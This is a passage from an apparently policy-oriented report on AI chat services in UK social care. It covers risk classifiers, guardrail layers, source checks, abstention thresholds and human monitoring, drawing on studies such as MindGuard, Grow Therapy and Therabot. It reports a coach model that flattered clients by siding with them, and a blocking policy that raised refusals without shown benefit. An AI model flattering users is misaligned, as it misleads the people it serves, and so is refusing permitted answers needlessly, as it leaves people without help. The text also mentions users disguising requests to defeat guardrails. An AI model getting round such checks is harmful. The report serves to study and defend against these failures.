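Some services ask users to review the answers themselves. *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service's standard public record for this AI tool, states under "Human review" that users can see which pages informed an answer and are encouraged to check them. A second language model screens each answer before it is sent, and staff can examine answers afterwards, but the user is the only person who can check an answer before it is used.

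Human reviewers have errors to look for. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the tool's accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. The Government Digital Service says the tool answered more than 15,000 questions in the first weeks after its soft launch in 2026 and performed as well as in its pilot. If the score means that one answer in ten is inaccurate, users received about 1,500 inaccurate answers in that time, though many of the errors were probably minor.

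The links help someone who doubts an answer and has the time and skill to compare it with an official page. *About GOV.UK Chat* tells users that the links make it simple to double-check. But in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. Opening a long page about pensions on a phone is extra work, and users who already trust GOV.UK have little reason to do it.

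Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, an opinion piece, argues that including links does not make a chat equivalent to a search engine, because the service has already selected and interpreted the information for the user. This seems right. People reading search results know they still have to work out what applies to them, but a clear, personal answer gives them good reason to think this has been done.

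The Government Digital Service can argue that its tool makes no decisions and that most adults can check a tax deadline. Many users of a care service can't check an answer about their care, and some who ask in Urdu by voice note can't read the council's page because it is only in English.

Even a careful user can find only errors that the linked page contradicts. If the council's directory still lists a lunch club that has closed, a user who follows the link will find the same wrong information there. Checking the link also won't show that the chat missed something the user said, such as a mention of an empty fridge in a question about a stairlift.

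## What can guardrails do in the reviewer's place?

Guardrails can check every reply within seconds, at any hour, and as thoroughly at the end of the week as at the start. Each one checks for a different kind of mistake, so a service normally needs several. Together they protect users well only if they don't all miss the same messages.

### One message through the layers

Suppose a daughter writes to the invented council service at ten on a Friday evening. She asks whether her family must pay for home care visits the carer missed. She adds that nobody has come since Wednesday and her father's tablets have run out. A layered service would take her message through five steps before deciding what to send. The delays below are rough.

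| Step | What it stops | What it lets through | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on topics | Questions outside the service's role | Danger mentioned in a permitted question | Under a second |
| Risk classifier | Messages that resemble known disclosures | Hints, private codes and dangers missing from its training | Under a second for a small model |
| Search of approved text | Many invented answers | Outdated pages and pages on the wrong subject | Under a second |
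| Drafting | Some unsafe replies, if the model follows its instructions | Fluent errors and omissions | A few seconds |
| Check against sources | Claims that the approved text doesn't support | Errors in that text, and anything the draft leaves out | A few more seconds |

The topic limit allows her message because home care charges are a permitted subject. It would have blocked a question about whether her father could safely go two days without his tablets. A refusal alone would leave him without help, so the risk classifier should check every message, including the blocked ones.

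A classifier trained only on suicide would probably not flag her message, but one trained on neglect should. The search finds the council's page on charges, which says that families don't pay for a missed visit if they report it within seven days. The model's draft says that the family won't have to pay but leaves out the deadline. The source check can catch that, because the deadline is on the page. But it has no basis for flagging that the draft ignores the tablets, which the page doesn't mention, so her father's protection depends on the classifier.

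Checking the draft also makes the wait feel longer. Many chat systems show each word as the model writes it, but a service that checks finished drafts has to hold back the whole reply.

The service can then send the draft, send fixed wording that staff wrote in advance, decline to answer, or hand over to a member of staff. Handover would suit the daughter best, but on a Friday night there may be nobody to take it. The next best reply is probably fixed wording with the numbers of the council's emergency team and NHS 111, followed by the corrected answer about charges. Similarly, the system at SonderMind (2026), an American mental-health company, shows crisis resources and continues the conversation when a disclosure doesn't suggest an active crisis, and sends a fixed block only when the risk is high. Showing resources and continuing the conversation would have helped the exhausted carer who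 asked about respite care and got only a helpline number.

### Choosing a threshold

A classifier normally scores each message, and the service raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disclosures but also causes more false alarms, because some harmless messages score higher than some real disclosures.

Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *MindGuard* for six classifiers, including two they had built at the health company Sword Health. Psychologists played patients in 67 conversations with a chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled the 1,134 messages. The table shows how often four of the classifiers flagged a harmless message. The last column applies the difference to the invented service's 990 harmless conversations a week, treating the per-message rates as if they were per conversation.

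| Classifier | False alarms at 90% sensitivity | False alarms at 95% sensitivity | Extra false alarms a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 5.4% | 23 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.8% | 22 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 13.3% | 49 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.3% | 79.9% | 85 |

Raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% would catch 26 more disclosures a year. With MindGuard 8B, it would also add nearly 1,200 false alarms, or about 46 for each extra disclosure. That is worthwhile if an alarm only adds a phone number to the reply, but much harder to justify if a member of staff has to ring the user each time. A service can therefore use a low threshold for adding a phone number and a higher one for interrupting the conversation or alerting staff.

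If *p* is the probability that a message is a disclosure, *M* the harm of missing one and *F* the harm of a false alarm, the service should raise an alarm when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. This works only if the classifier's score is a true probability, and raw scores often aren't.

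Only about 42 of the 1,134 messages contained a risk, so the difference between 90% and 95% sensitivity is about two messages. The false alarm rates are also per message. If each harmless conversation contains six messages from the user, and each message has an independent 5.4% chance of a false alarm, 28% of these conversations will contain at least one. The invented service would then have about 280 false alarms a week instead of 53. The real figure would probably be lower, because false alarms tend to cluster in the same conversations. A council should ask its supplier whether the rate it quotes is per message or per conversation.

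### What a second layer adds

Suppose the invented council buys a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% per conversation. Each week, it catches nine of the ten disclosures and raises about 50 false alarms. It misses the other disclosure, which adds up to 52 missed a year.

The council then adds a second check that also catches 90% of disclosures. If the second check's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches 90% of the remaining 52 and leaves about five a year. But if it tends to miss the same kinds of disclosure as the first and catches only half of the 52, 26 remain.

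In both cases the supplier can truthfully describe each check as 90% sensitive, because each one alone misses 52 of the year's 520 disclosures. The difference is how many of those 52 are the same. The share that both checks miss is

*m*₁ × *c*

where *m*₁ is the share that the first check misses, and *c* is the share of those that the second check also misses. With independent checks, this is 10% × 10% = 1%. With shared blind spots, it is 10% × 50% = 5%.

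Testing each check separately can't show which case applies. The council has to run the second check on disclosures that the first one missed. The Ash audit did this, and the answering model gave crisis resources in 77 of 80 such cases. Stamatis and colleagues report that Ash's classifier was trained on real users' messages and has no access to the answering model's output. That separation may partly explain the good result.

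Layers are harder to keep independent when they all rely on language models trained on similar text. Farinhas and colleagues used one model, GLM-4.6, to play the patients in their training conversations, label those patients' messages, and later judge whether the finished classifiers made a chatbot safer. Any kind of disclosure that GLM-4.6 doesn't recognise could therefore have been missed at all three stages. The test that used psychologists' labels doesn't have this weakness.

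A council can make its guardrails more independent of each other by adding one that works in a completely different way. For example, the chat could begin every conversation by asking whether anyone is in danger or without food, heating or medicine. The daughter would probably say yes, however the classifier had labelled her message. The question would be less help to the woman whose nephew may be reading over her shoulder.

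Two checks can also be combined to reduce false alarms, by raising an alarm only when both agree. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, did this with a fast classifier and a slower reasoning model that examined only the flagged messages. They report in their supplement that, on one public set of messages, specificity rose from 90.0% to 98.4% while sensitivity fell from 88.8% to 87.7%. In the invented service, that would mean about 16 false alarms a week instead of 99, but six more missed disclosures a year. If either check can raise an alarm alone, false alarms increase. Two independent checks, each with 95% specificity, would together raise about 97 false alarms a week, almost twice as many as one.

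### What classifiers catch

General safety filters can be very poor at detecting the dangers that matter most in social care. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared a filter from the health company Verily with two general filters on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about a crisis. Most of the researchers work for Verily.

| Share of messages caught | Any crisis | Suicide | Abuse | Neglect |
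|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | 75.9% | 76.2% | 94.8% | 51.3% |
| OpenAI Omni Moderation | 41.9% | 67.5% | 49.3% | 9.7% |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the developers of the general filters didn't intend them to detect neglect. But a council that switched on such a filter and assumed it covered safeguarding could miss nine in ten messages about neglect.

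Verily's own results also look better than they would in practice. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, and the harmless ones were about routine matters such as appointments and insurance. On a second set of messages, all written by people and related to mental health, the filter's specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. In the invented service, false alarms would rise from about eight a week to 140. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people need to check the alarms.

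Indirect wording is harder for classifiers. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes an open-source classifier developed with the Canadian research institute Mila. On 1,200 synthetic examples, the classifier scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. On a smaller set of indirect and coded messages, it caught about 89%.

Some hints of suicide risk would be difficult for anyone to classify. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a simulated user had set up automatic bill payments, written down passwords and left documents in a folder for a niece. Models praised this as practical and missed the signs of suicide preparation. Many older people do these things for good reasons, sometimes because a social worker suggested it. A classifier that flagged them all would raise too many false alarms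 to be useful, so the chat has to ask a follow-up question.

Professionals also disagree about what counts as danger. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainee clinical psychologists rated 94 messages for severity and chose the same level for only 59. A classifier's measured sensitivity therefore depends on whose labels the researchers use. Partly because earlier tests did not account for such disagreement, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *VEILED-SH*, published 10,003 prompts for testing responses to indirect expressions of distress. Many of the prompts draw on sources from Singapore, so a British council would need to add prompts that reflect how its own residents hint at distress.

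### Long conversations

The evidence on long conversations is fairly encouraging. Areias and colleagues tested their combined system on 662 synthetic conversations, which psychologists had labelled message by message. It caught 92% of the conversations that contained a risk, with a specificity of 85%, and did no worse in longer conversations.

A conversation counts as caught if the system flags it at any point, but the system flagged only 57% of the individual messages that at least one psychologist considered risky. Its first alarm came on average 1.9 turns later than the psychologists', although most conversations had little or no delay. With each turn of delay, someone in danger receives another ordinary reply. The system was also wrong about 31% of the messages it flagged as harm to others, a category that includes abuse and neglect of older adults, but only 9% of those it flagged as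 self-harm. A safeguarding team could therefore receive more needless alarms than a suicide prevention team.

Detecting a risk helps only if the reply improves. When the system detected a risk, it gave the answering model instructions on how to respond. With this guardrail, the estimated chance that psychologists would consider a response proper rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B. Roughly one response in nine still fell short, and these estimates are quite uncertain.

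Farinhas and colleagues staged conversations that began with ordinary stress and introduced a crisis partway through. Without a classifier, a chatbot based on GLM-4.6 continued without responding to the crisis in 25.1% of them. With the smaller MindGuard classifier, this fell to 7.6%.

Some users also try to defeat guardrails, for example by disguising a request for dangerous information. Stamatis and colleagues found that a small change in how testers framed a request generally made models more likely to give harmful answers. A council can't block every attempt, but it can limit the damage by denying the chat access to other people's records and the ability to change care visits.

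### Languages other than English

Annie accepts about 40 languages, but safety classifiers generally work best in English. *CultureGuard* (2025) compares several classifiers on harmful prompts, using the same combined measure as Mila's test but on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 58 in English, 37 in Arabic and 36 in Hindi. PolyGuard-Qwen, trained on many languages, scored 77, 62 and 61. The prompts covered harmful content in general, so the gap between languages may be different for disclosures.

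*AfriGuard* (2026) found a similar gap for ten African languages. It also found that models sometimes answered unsafe requests with broken or irrelevant text, which a test can wrongly count as a safe refusal. A care service that did the same would record a safe outcome for a user who had received no usable answer.

One reason for the gap is that developers often train multilingual classifiers on machine translations of English messages, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Translated examples are unlikely to include the way a Punjabi-speaking grandmother in Bradford would hint that she is going hungry. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. A council therefore has to test each language it offers.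 At 300 test messages per language, Annie's 40 languages would require 12,000 messages.

Translating messages into English first might reduce the work. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found that translation could preserve a classifier's performance on calls in Levantine Arabic, although the result needs confirming on other data. Accuracy figures can be misleading. One model in the same study missed every high-risk call but was still 70% accurate, because 70% of the calls weren't high-risk. In the invented service, a classifier that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

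### Checking a draft against its sources

A source check divides the draft into separate claims and compares each one with the approved text. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) calculates faithfulness, the share of claims that the sources support, and a hallucination rate, the share that they contradict. If the sources support four of a draft's five claims and don't mention the fifth, its faithfulness is 80% and its hallucination rate is zero. MedRAGChecker also counts contradictions separately for dangerous subjects, such as a drug's side effects. A council could do the same for deadlines and charges, and use ordinary software to check every phone number against an approved list.

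Answers based on retrieved text still contain errors. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports average faithfulness between 0.89 and 0.90 for every search method tested. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports averages above 0.96 for GPT-5.1, with one answer as low as 0.67, but GPT-5.1 scored its own answers. *SoK* (2026) cites an older study in which legal research tools with retrieval had hallucination rates of up to 33%, contrary to their suppliers' claims.

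With an average of 0.90, more than one answer in ten can still contain an error. If each answer contained five claims, and each claim had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 41% of answers would contain at least one error. In practice, errors probably cluster in the harder answers, which would reduce that share.

The biomedical study also shows how a source check can fail completely. When the researchers gave the model no sources, its faithfulness score rose to 0.98 because their scoring tool penalised only contradictions, and there was nothing to contradict. A council's check should therefore also stop claims that no source supports.

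Even a strict check will approve an answer that matches the wrong page. *LatentAudit* (2026) tests this problem by replacing the right passage with one on a similar subject. In the daughter's case, the search might find the page on charges for care homes, and the draft could repeat it accurately.

### Checking what the draft leaves out

To catch an omission, a check needs rules about what a reply must contain. Lyu and colleagues wrote four such rules with the two trainee psychologists. For example, a reply to someone in crisis must include a recognised crisis contact, and no reply may name a medicine and tell the user how to take it. A language model answers narrow factual questions about the user's message and the draft reply, such as whether the draft refers the user to a professional. Ordinary software looks for the American emergency and crisis numbers, then applies the rules. Staff can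 see which answer led the software to block a reply.

The researchers compared this with an LLM judge, which was given the same rules and made its own decisions. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis contact, the judge flagged 55 as needing one added. When asked only whether those 55 replies contained a contact, the same model found one in 54. The model could evidently find the contact but didn't apply the rule correctly.

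The rule-based check also did worse on false alarms, treating 48.1% of the messages that psychologists had labelled non-crisis as crises, against 28.4% for the judge. Clear rules make errors easier to trace, but they don't help much if the answers they depend on are wrong.

### When the system is unsure

A system can also abstain, which means declining to answer when it is too uncertain. This requires an estimate of its uncertainty. Developers can get one from the probability the model gave to each word it chose, or by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. They can also ask the model how confident it is, or measure how closely the retrieved passages match the question.

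A good confidence estimate is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. It also has to separate good answers from bad ones. Suppose 60 of the invented service's 6,000 weekly replies are flawed, and the service withholds the 600 replies with the lowest confidence. With a useful estimate, it might catch 40 of the flawed replies and let 20 reach users, whereas with an estimate no better than chance, it would catch about six and let 54 through. Either way, it would also withhold more than 500 good replies a week.

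There seems to be little published evidence on how well these estimates work in care services, and a model's answers can be consistent or confident but wrong. Lyu and colleagues ran their judge three times and got the same verdicts each time, including those that wrongly required crisis contacts. Some of this agreement was inevitable because they had set the model to choose its most likely word every time. But a model that misapplies a rule will often misapply it in the same way each time it is run. It can also assign high confidence to the claim that a closed lunch club is open, because the directory lists it as open.

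*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that models gave more uncertain responses in languages with little training data. If a council used one confidence threshold for everyone, its chatbot could therefore refuse more often to answer speakers of these languages, who already find it hardest to phone.

Lyu and colleagues tried the most cautious policy, in which the software assumes the worst whenever it can't establish a fact. They tested it on 500 prompts that looked risky but that most safety models had judged harmless. Revising the rules and the questions put to the model raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16%. The rule changes accounted for six of the 50 extra blocks, and the reworded questions for the other 44. The psychologists kept the policy after seeing these results, although nobody had shown that it caught any crisis that a less cautious one would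 have missed.

The harm from abstaining depends on what the user receives instead of an answer. If the chat has low confidence in its answer about the charges for missed visits and tells the daughter only that it can't help, her father is still without his tablets. Including the emergency team's number in the fixed wording would at least let her ring someone that night.

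## What can monitoring catch after a reply has been sent?

The daughter who wrote at ten on a Friday night might have received a correct answer about charges and nothing about her father's tablets. Monitoring can't take that reply back, but somebody who sees the conversation at five past ten can still ring her and arrange the tablets. If nobody reads it until Monday morning, her father will have gone another two and a half days without them. If a manager first sees it in a monthly review, the council can do little more than make sure the chat asks the next carer about medicine.

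Live monitoring can pause a conversation or pass it to staff, while a later audit mainly protects later users. A service needs both, because live monitoring covers only dangers that somebody has anticipated. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of published studies, found that most of those studies reported no human monitoring during chatbot use.

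### Grow Therapy's 350,000 conversations

The most complete account of monitoring at scale comes from Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians. Its AI coach talks to patients between therapy sessions. Scult and colleagues describe how the company supervised 352,649 conversations over ten months, or roughly 8,000 a week.

Much of the safety work happens before launch. Clinical psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which limit it to helping clients reflect and practise skills. It must not diagnose, recommend medicines, change a treatment plan or handle a crisis, and should direct clients to their therapist instead. The company tests each new version on simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking more medicine than prescribed. Outside security specialists also try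 to make the coach break its rules.

During a real conversation, a second language model reads each message from the client while the coach drafts its reply. If a message raises concern, the system checks on the client's safety. A client who describes conflict with a partner, for example, may be asked whether they feel safe at home. If the danger seems serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the therapist, who decides whether the client can use the coach again.

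This second model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, but it doesn't check the coach's replies for mistakes. If the coach gave bad advice in answer to a harmless message, the company would find out only afterwards.

After a conversation ends, an LLM judge scores it for qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and social workers then read a selection. They prioritize safety alerts and read a larger share of the conversations that scored badly or ran unusually long. They also read a random sample of conversations the software had not flagged.

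This reading uncovered two faults. One was that the safety model treated panic symptoms as a crisis, so it interrupted clients and sent them to a crisis line they didn't need. The company adjusted the thresholds and says this reduced needless interruptions without making the system worse at detecting real danger.

The coach was also taking clients' side in their quarrels, accepting their account of other people instead of helping them think about their own part. The company traced this to how much of the earlier conversation the coach could see, since the longer a client complained, the more closely the coach adopted their view. Showing the coach less of the conversation improved its scores. A live alarm for suicide or violence would probably have missed this fault, but the fault matters in social care, where the son asking about his mother's pension may also be giving one side of a story.

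### How much "four times" means

When clinicians checked the judge's work, they found that flagged conversations were poor about four times as often as unflagged ones. The judge helps clinicians find problems, but it could still miss most of them.

Suppose a judge in the invented council service flags 100 of the week's 1,000 conversations. Suppose also that 8% of the flagged conversations are poor, compared with 2% of the others, a ratio of four to one. Then 8 flagged conversations and 18 unflagged ones are poor, so the judge has found only 8 of the 26 poor conversations, or 31%. Grow Therapy's judge may do better or worse, because the account does not include the share of conversations it flags.

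Scult and colleagues also leave out the figures a council would most want: the share of real crises the safety model missed, its false alarm rate, and how quickly therapists responded to alerts. They report that the client sounded more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but this figure comes from automated scoring with no comparison group, and a person can sound hopeful and still be in danger.

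The company's employees wrote most of the account, and the two outside authors have ties to the company, one as an adviser and the other as a research partner. The account is more credible because it describes faults, but in both cases it reports a successful repair. Grow Therapy's clients also already had a therapist who knew them and could receive an alert, while someone writing to a council for the first time has no such person.

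### Therabot's staff read everything afterwards

Researchers at Dartmouth College took a more labour-intensive approach when they tested Therabot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, giving 106 of them the chatbot and putting the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

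Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after it sent them, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reported that a person reviewed every message before it was sent, but this report is probably wrong, because staff had to contact participants to correct replies they had already received.

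Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a reply, for example one that gave medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,000 in total, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. At that rate, the invented service would need three corrections a week. But the rate covers only the mistakes that staff noticed, and people who read thousands of mostly good replies tend to miss some. Safety interventions were frequent, at about one for every seven people who had the chatbot, although some people may have needed more than one.

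Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants who used Therabot had average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. People on the waiting list also improved. After eight weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points without it, so about half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant.

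No group used Therabot without staff, and when the results came out, Heinz said that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. Valley News (2026) reported that Therabot was still available only in research studies in August 2026, and that Heinz couldn't say when or whether it would reach the market.

### Reading one conversation in twenty

Few councils would have enough staff to read every conversation, as the Therabot team did. Suppose staff at the invented service read a random 5% of its conversations, which is 50 a week, and the chat has a fault that occurs once in every 1,000 conversations, such as confirming a care visit that it hasn't booked. About one person a week would encounter the fault, and each of their conversations would have a 5% chance of being read. On average, it would take 20 weeks for staff to see the fault, and by then it would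 have affected about 20 people.

More generally, the average wait in weeks is

1 / (*N* × *f* × *s*)

where *N* is the number of conversations a week, *f* is the share that contain the fault, and *s* is the share that somebody reads. Here that is 1 / (1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05), or 20.

The wait can easily be longer than the average, with a 37% chance that 20 weeks of reading will turn up no examples. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reader needs to read about 3,000 conversations, which takes 60 weeks. The sample would find only about five of the 104 disclosures that the service's original check misses each year.

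The reader can find a fault sooner by concentrating on conversations a judge has flagged. Suppose again that the judge flags 100 a week and that the fault is four times as common among them as among the rest. The table shows the average wait for four ways of choosing the 50 conversations, assuming the reader recognises the fault on sight.

| Conversations read each week | Average wait for a fault the judge tends to flag | Average wait for a fault the judge never flags |
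|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 50 flagged | 6.5 weeks | Never found |
| 40 flagged, 10 unflagged | 8 weeks | 90 weeks |
| 25 flagged, 25 unflagged | 10 weeks | 36 weeks |

Reading only flagged conversations finds faults the judge recognises about three times as fast as reading conversations at random, but it can never reveal the faults the judge misses. Splitting the reading evenly between flagged and random conversations finds the first kind about twice as fast as random reading and still gives the reader some chance of finding the second. A new service should probably start with an even split, because nobody yet knows what its judge misses.

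The random part of the sample also gives the council a fair estimate of how often its chat goes wrong. In the earlier example, 8% of flagged conversations were poor, compared with 2.6% of all conversations. A manager who saw only the flagged ones would think poor conversations were three times as common as they were, and might also think the chat was getting worse when the judge had only become stricter.

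How often staff read transcripts also matters. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health* describes a German study in which two researchers read anonymised transcripts twice a week. That is more often than in many services, but a failure could still go unnoticed for three or four days. The study didn't measure how often its automatic risk detection missed someone at risk or raised a false alarm.

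### Someone has to answer the alert

How quickly monitoring leads to human review depends on whether anyone is waiting for the alerts. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health*, describe software at a large American telehealth provider that searched patients' messages to their clinicians for signs of crisis and posted the messages it flagged to a team of specialists. In October 2022, the specialists typically assessed these messages 8 to 13 minutes after patients sent them. Responses to chat messages had previously taken more than nine hours on average. Almost all of the remaining delay came before the alert appeared, and a specialist usually looked at the alert within a minute of its appearing.

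About two-thirds of the alerts were for real crises, which gave the specialists good reason to answer promptly. Swaminathan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.5%, but their counts of missed messages don't agree. They list 28 crises among the messages that a keyword filter had excluded, yet their analysis of failures includes only four. If 28 is right, the sensitivity was about 93%. The provider's staff also reviewed the messages that the software hadn't flagged, so a person eventually read the ones it missed, which may never happen in fully automated chat.

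Training also helps moderators respond faster. In *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, the median time for moderators to answer a crisis message fell from 2 hours 23 minutes to 47 minutes when software began sorting the messages, and to 29 minutes after the moderators took a training course.

*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* reports no industry standard for how quickly a person who discloses suicide risk should receive crisis contacts, so a council has to set its own target. Moderators in that study took 245 seconds on average, but the researchers measured from the moderator's last assessment question, and the person in danger has been waiting since they sent their message. The times also varied widely, so a council should look at its slowest responses as well as its average.

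With the better classifier from the previous section, the invented service gets about 59 alerts a week, nine of them real. At ten minutes each, they take staff about ten hours. If a fifth arrive outside office hours, in line with Annie's usage, there are 12 alerts on nights and weekends, perhaps two of them real disclosures. Those 12 need only two hours of work, but somebody has to be available for the 128 hours a week outside office hours. Sending them to the team that already handles social care emergencies at night would make sense, provided that team has agreed to it and can open the conversation.

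Most alerts may need little follow-up. In a pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and found that no one met the threshold for a phone call. But the pilot excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which a council can't do.

Grow Therapy's alerts go to the online portal of the therapist, who may be asleep or with another client. Bradford's advice team works from nine to five, and the Local Government Association doesn't explain who, if anyone, reads Annie's alerts at night. In both services, a user in danger at two in the morning may have no help except what appears on the screen.

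### Reaching the person

Even staff who read messages promptly need a way to contact the user. The telehealth provider's alerts contained a link to the patient's medical record. Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how Therabot's staff could call or text participants. Annie asks its users not to enter personal details, which protects their privacy but can leave staff with an alert and no name or address. People who write on WhatsApp are easier to reach because the council can message them there. Bradford evidently found a way to reach the people it gave food parcels to, but the case study doesn't explain how.

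An anonymous chat could ask for contact details only when they are needed. After a disclosure, it could offer a call from staff and ask which number is safe to use, and when. Asking this matters for the woman whose nephew has moved in, because he might answer an unexpected call from the council. Staff could also join the chat while she still has it open. If she closes it without leaving a number, they can't help her further that night, so the automated reply has to include emergency contacts.

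Services differ on whether the chat should continue in the meantime. Grow Therapy pauses the conversation. Therabot continues it and shows a flashing button for emergency services and crisis lines, even if the person won't answer the staff's calls. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads Therabot, told Hepburn he would much rather people kept something they were already willing to use, because cutting them off could have serious consequences.

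No published trial seems to have compared these approaches. Pausing the chat removes the risk that the model will write something harmful to a person in crisis. But it can feel like the rejection that a psychologist in the Brown study described, especially if nobody takes over. For a council, pausing seems right when a staff member is ready to join the conversation. At other times, the chat should probably stay open, keep the emergency numbers visible and send only replies that staff wrote in advance.

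### When the system changes

Past test results become less reliable whenever a service changes, as happened with Tessa. The supplier may switch to a newer language model, or the finance team may rewrite the page on charges. The product behind Annie updates its content automatically, which keeps answers current, but a mistake on an approved page could also reach users before anyone has tested it. The Paypers reports that the Financial Conduct Authority found that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their AI systems changed.

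A council could send the same 300 test disclosures to the chat before every change of model or instructions. If the old version caught 80% of them and the new one 70%, the drop would be too large to be chance. With only 30 messages, the same drop could easily be chance. The test has to use the same judge each time, as Stamatis and colleagues did for their two batches of Ash conversations, or the council can't tell whether the chat or the judge has changed. Some of the messages should be new, in case the designers have tuned the system to the old ones.

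These tests should cover more than the fault that prompted the change. Grow Therapy gave its coach a shorter memory to stop it siding with clients. But Ash recognised a user's private code for suicide risk because it had access to the earlier conversation in which she had explained it. A shorter memory might therefore make the coach less likely to side with clients but more likely to miss signs of risk. Grow Therapy's separate safety model may compensate, but only testing it together with the coach would show whether it does.

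After a new version of Grow Therapy's coach passes its tests, the company gives it to some clients and keeps others on the old version to compare the two. Real clients reveal problems that invented ones don't, but those who get the new version bear the risk of any faults the tests missed. A council could reduce this risk by first trying new versions only in office hours, with staff watching. After a small edit to a page, such as adding a new charge, it would be enough to repeat the test questions that depend on that page.

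Monitoring does not work if the supplier can change the model without notice. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) warns that a general right to update a service can give the supplier considerable discretion, and recommends that the contract include a way to assess and approve changes. The article is about AI agents, but a council that buys a chat system has the same problem.

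### Near misses and switching off

Suppose the chat doesn't mention the tablets, but the daughter rings NHS 111 anyway. Her father comes to no harm, so a council that records only injuries will have no record of the failure. According to The Paypers, the Financial Conduct Authority expects the firms it regulates to report significant near misses with AI as well as failures. Care services have just as much reason to do so. A useful record would include the message, the reply, the system version, which checks failed, and how long a person took to notice.

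Users and front-line staff should also be able to report errors. Therabot's users could, and a member of the public exposed Tessa's advice. Councils that use the same product also need to share their reports, because if Norfolk finds that its assistant misses a certain kind of neglect, Bradford's may well miss it too.

Deciding when to stop is harder. Managers who have spent a year on a project can always find a reason to wait for more evidence, so the council should agree the rules for stopping before launch. Those rules might look like this.

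| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The chat encourages self-harm or tells someone to stop taking a medicine | Switch off generated replies at once |
| Alerts stop reaching the staff on duty | Show only emergency numbers and fixed wording until they work again |
| The weekly test finds too many missed disclosures | Go back to the previous version and investigate |
| An approved page is wrong | Remove the page, check who received the answer, and keep the rest running |

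The weekly test needs a set number of misses that triggers an alarm. Suppose testers send 50 hidden disclosures a week through a service that normally catches 90% of them. They should expect about five misses, and there is only about a 2% chance of ten or more. If the catch rate fell to 70%, that chance would be 96%. An alarm set at ten misses would therefore detect a serious decline within a week or so, and would go off falsely a little more than once a year on average. It is less sensitive to smaller declines. If the catch rate fell to 80%, the alarm would have only a 56% chance of going off in a given week. Testers who leave a phone number can also time how long staff take to ring them.

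Somebody on duty at night must have the authority and the means to apply these rules without waiting for the supplier. Users should then see a page with phone numbers and fixed advice, not an error message. But those numbers help only if someone answers them. A council that closed its phone line when the chat opened would have nowhere to send the week's 1,000 conversations, so its managers would be under great pressure to leave a faulty chat running.

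## What is lost without a person, even when the answers are right?

Suppose the invented council service never gave a wrong answer and caught all 520 of the year's disclosures. Many people who work in social care or rely on it would still object to the service, for reasons other than its accuracy.

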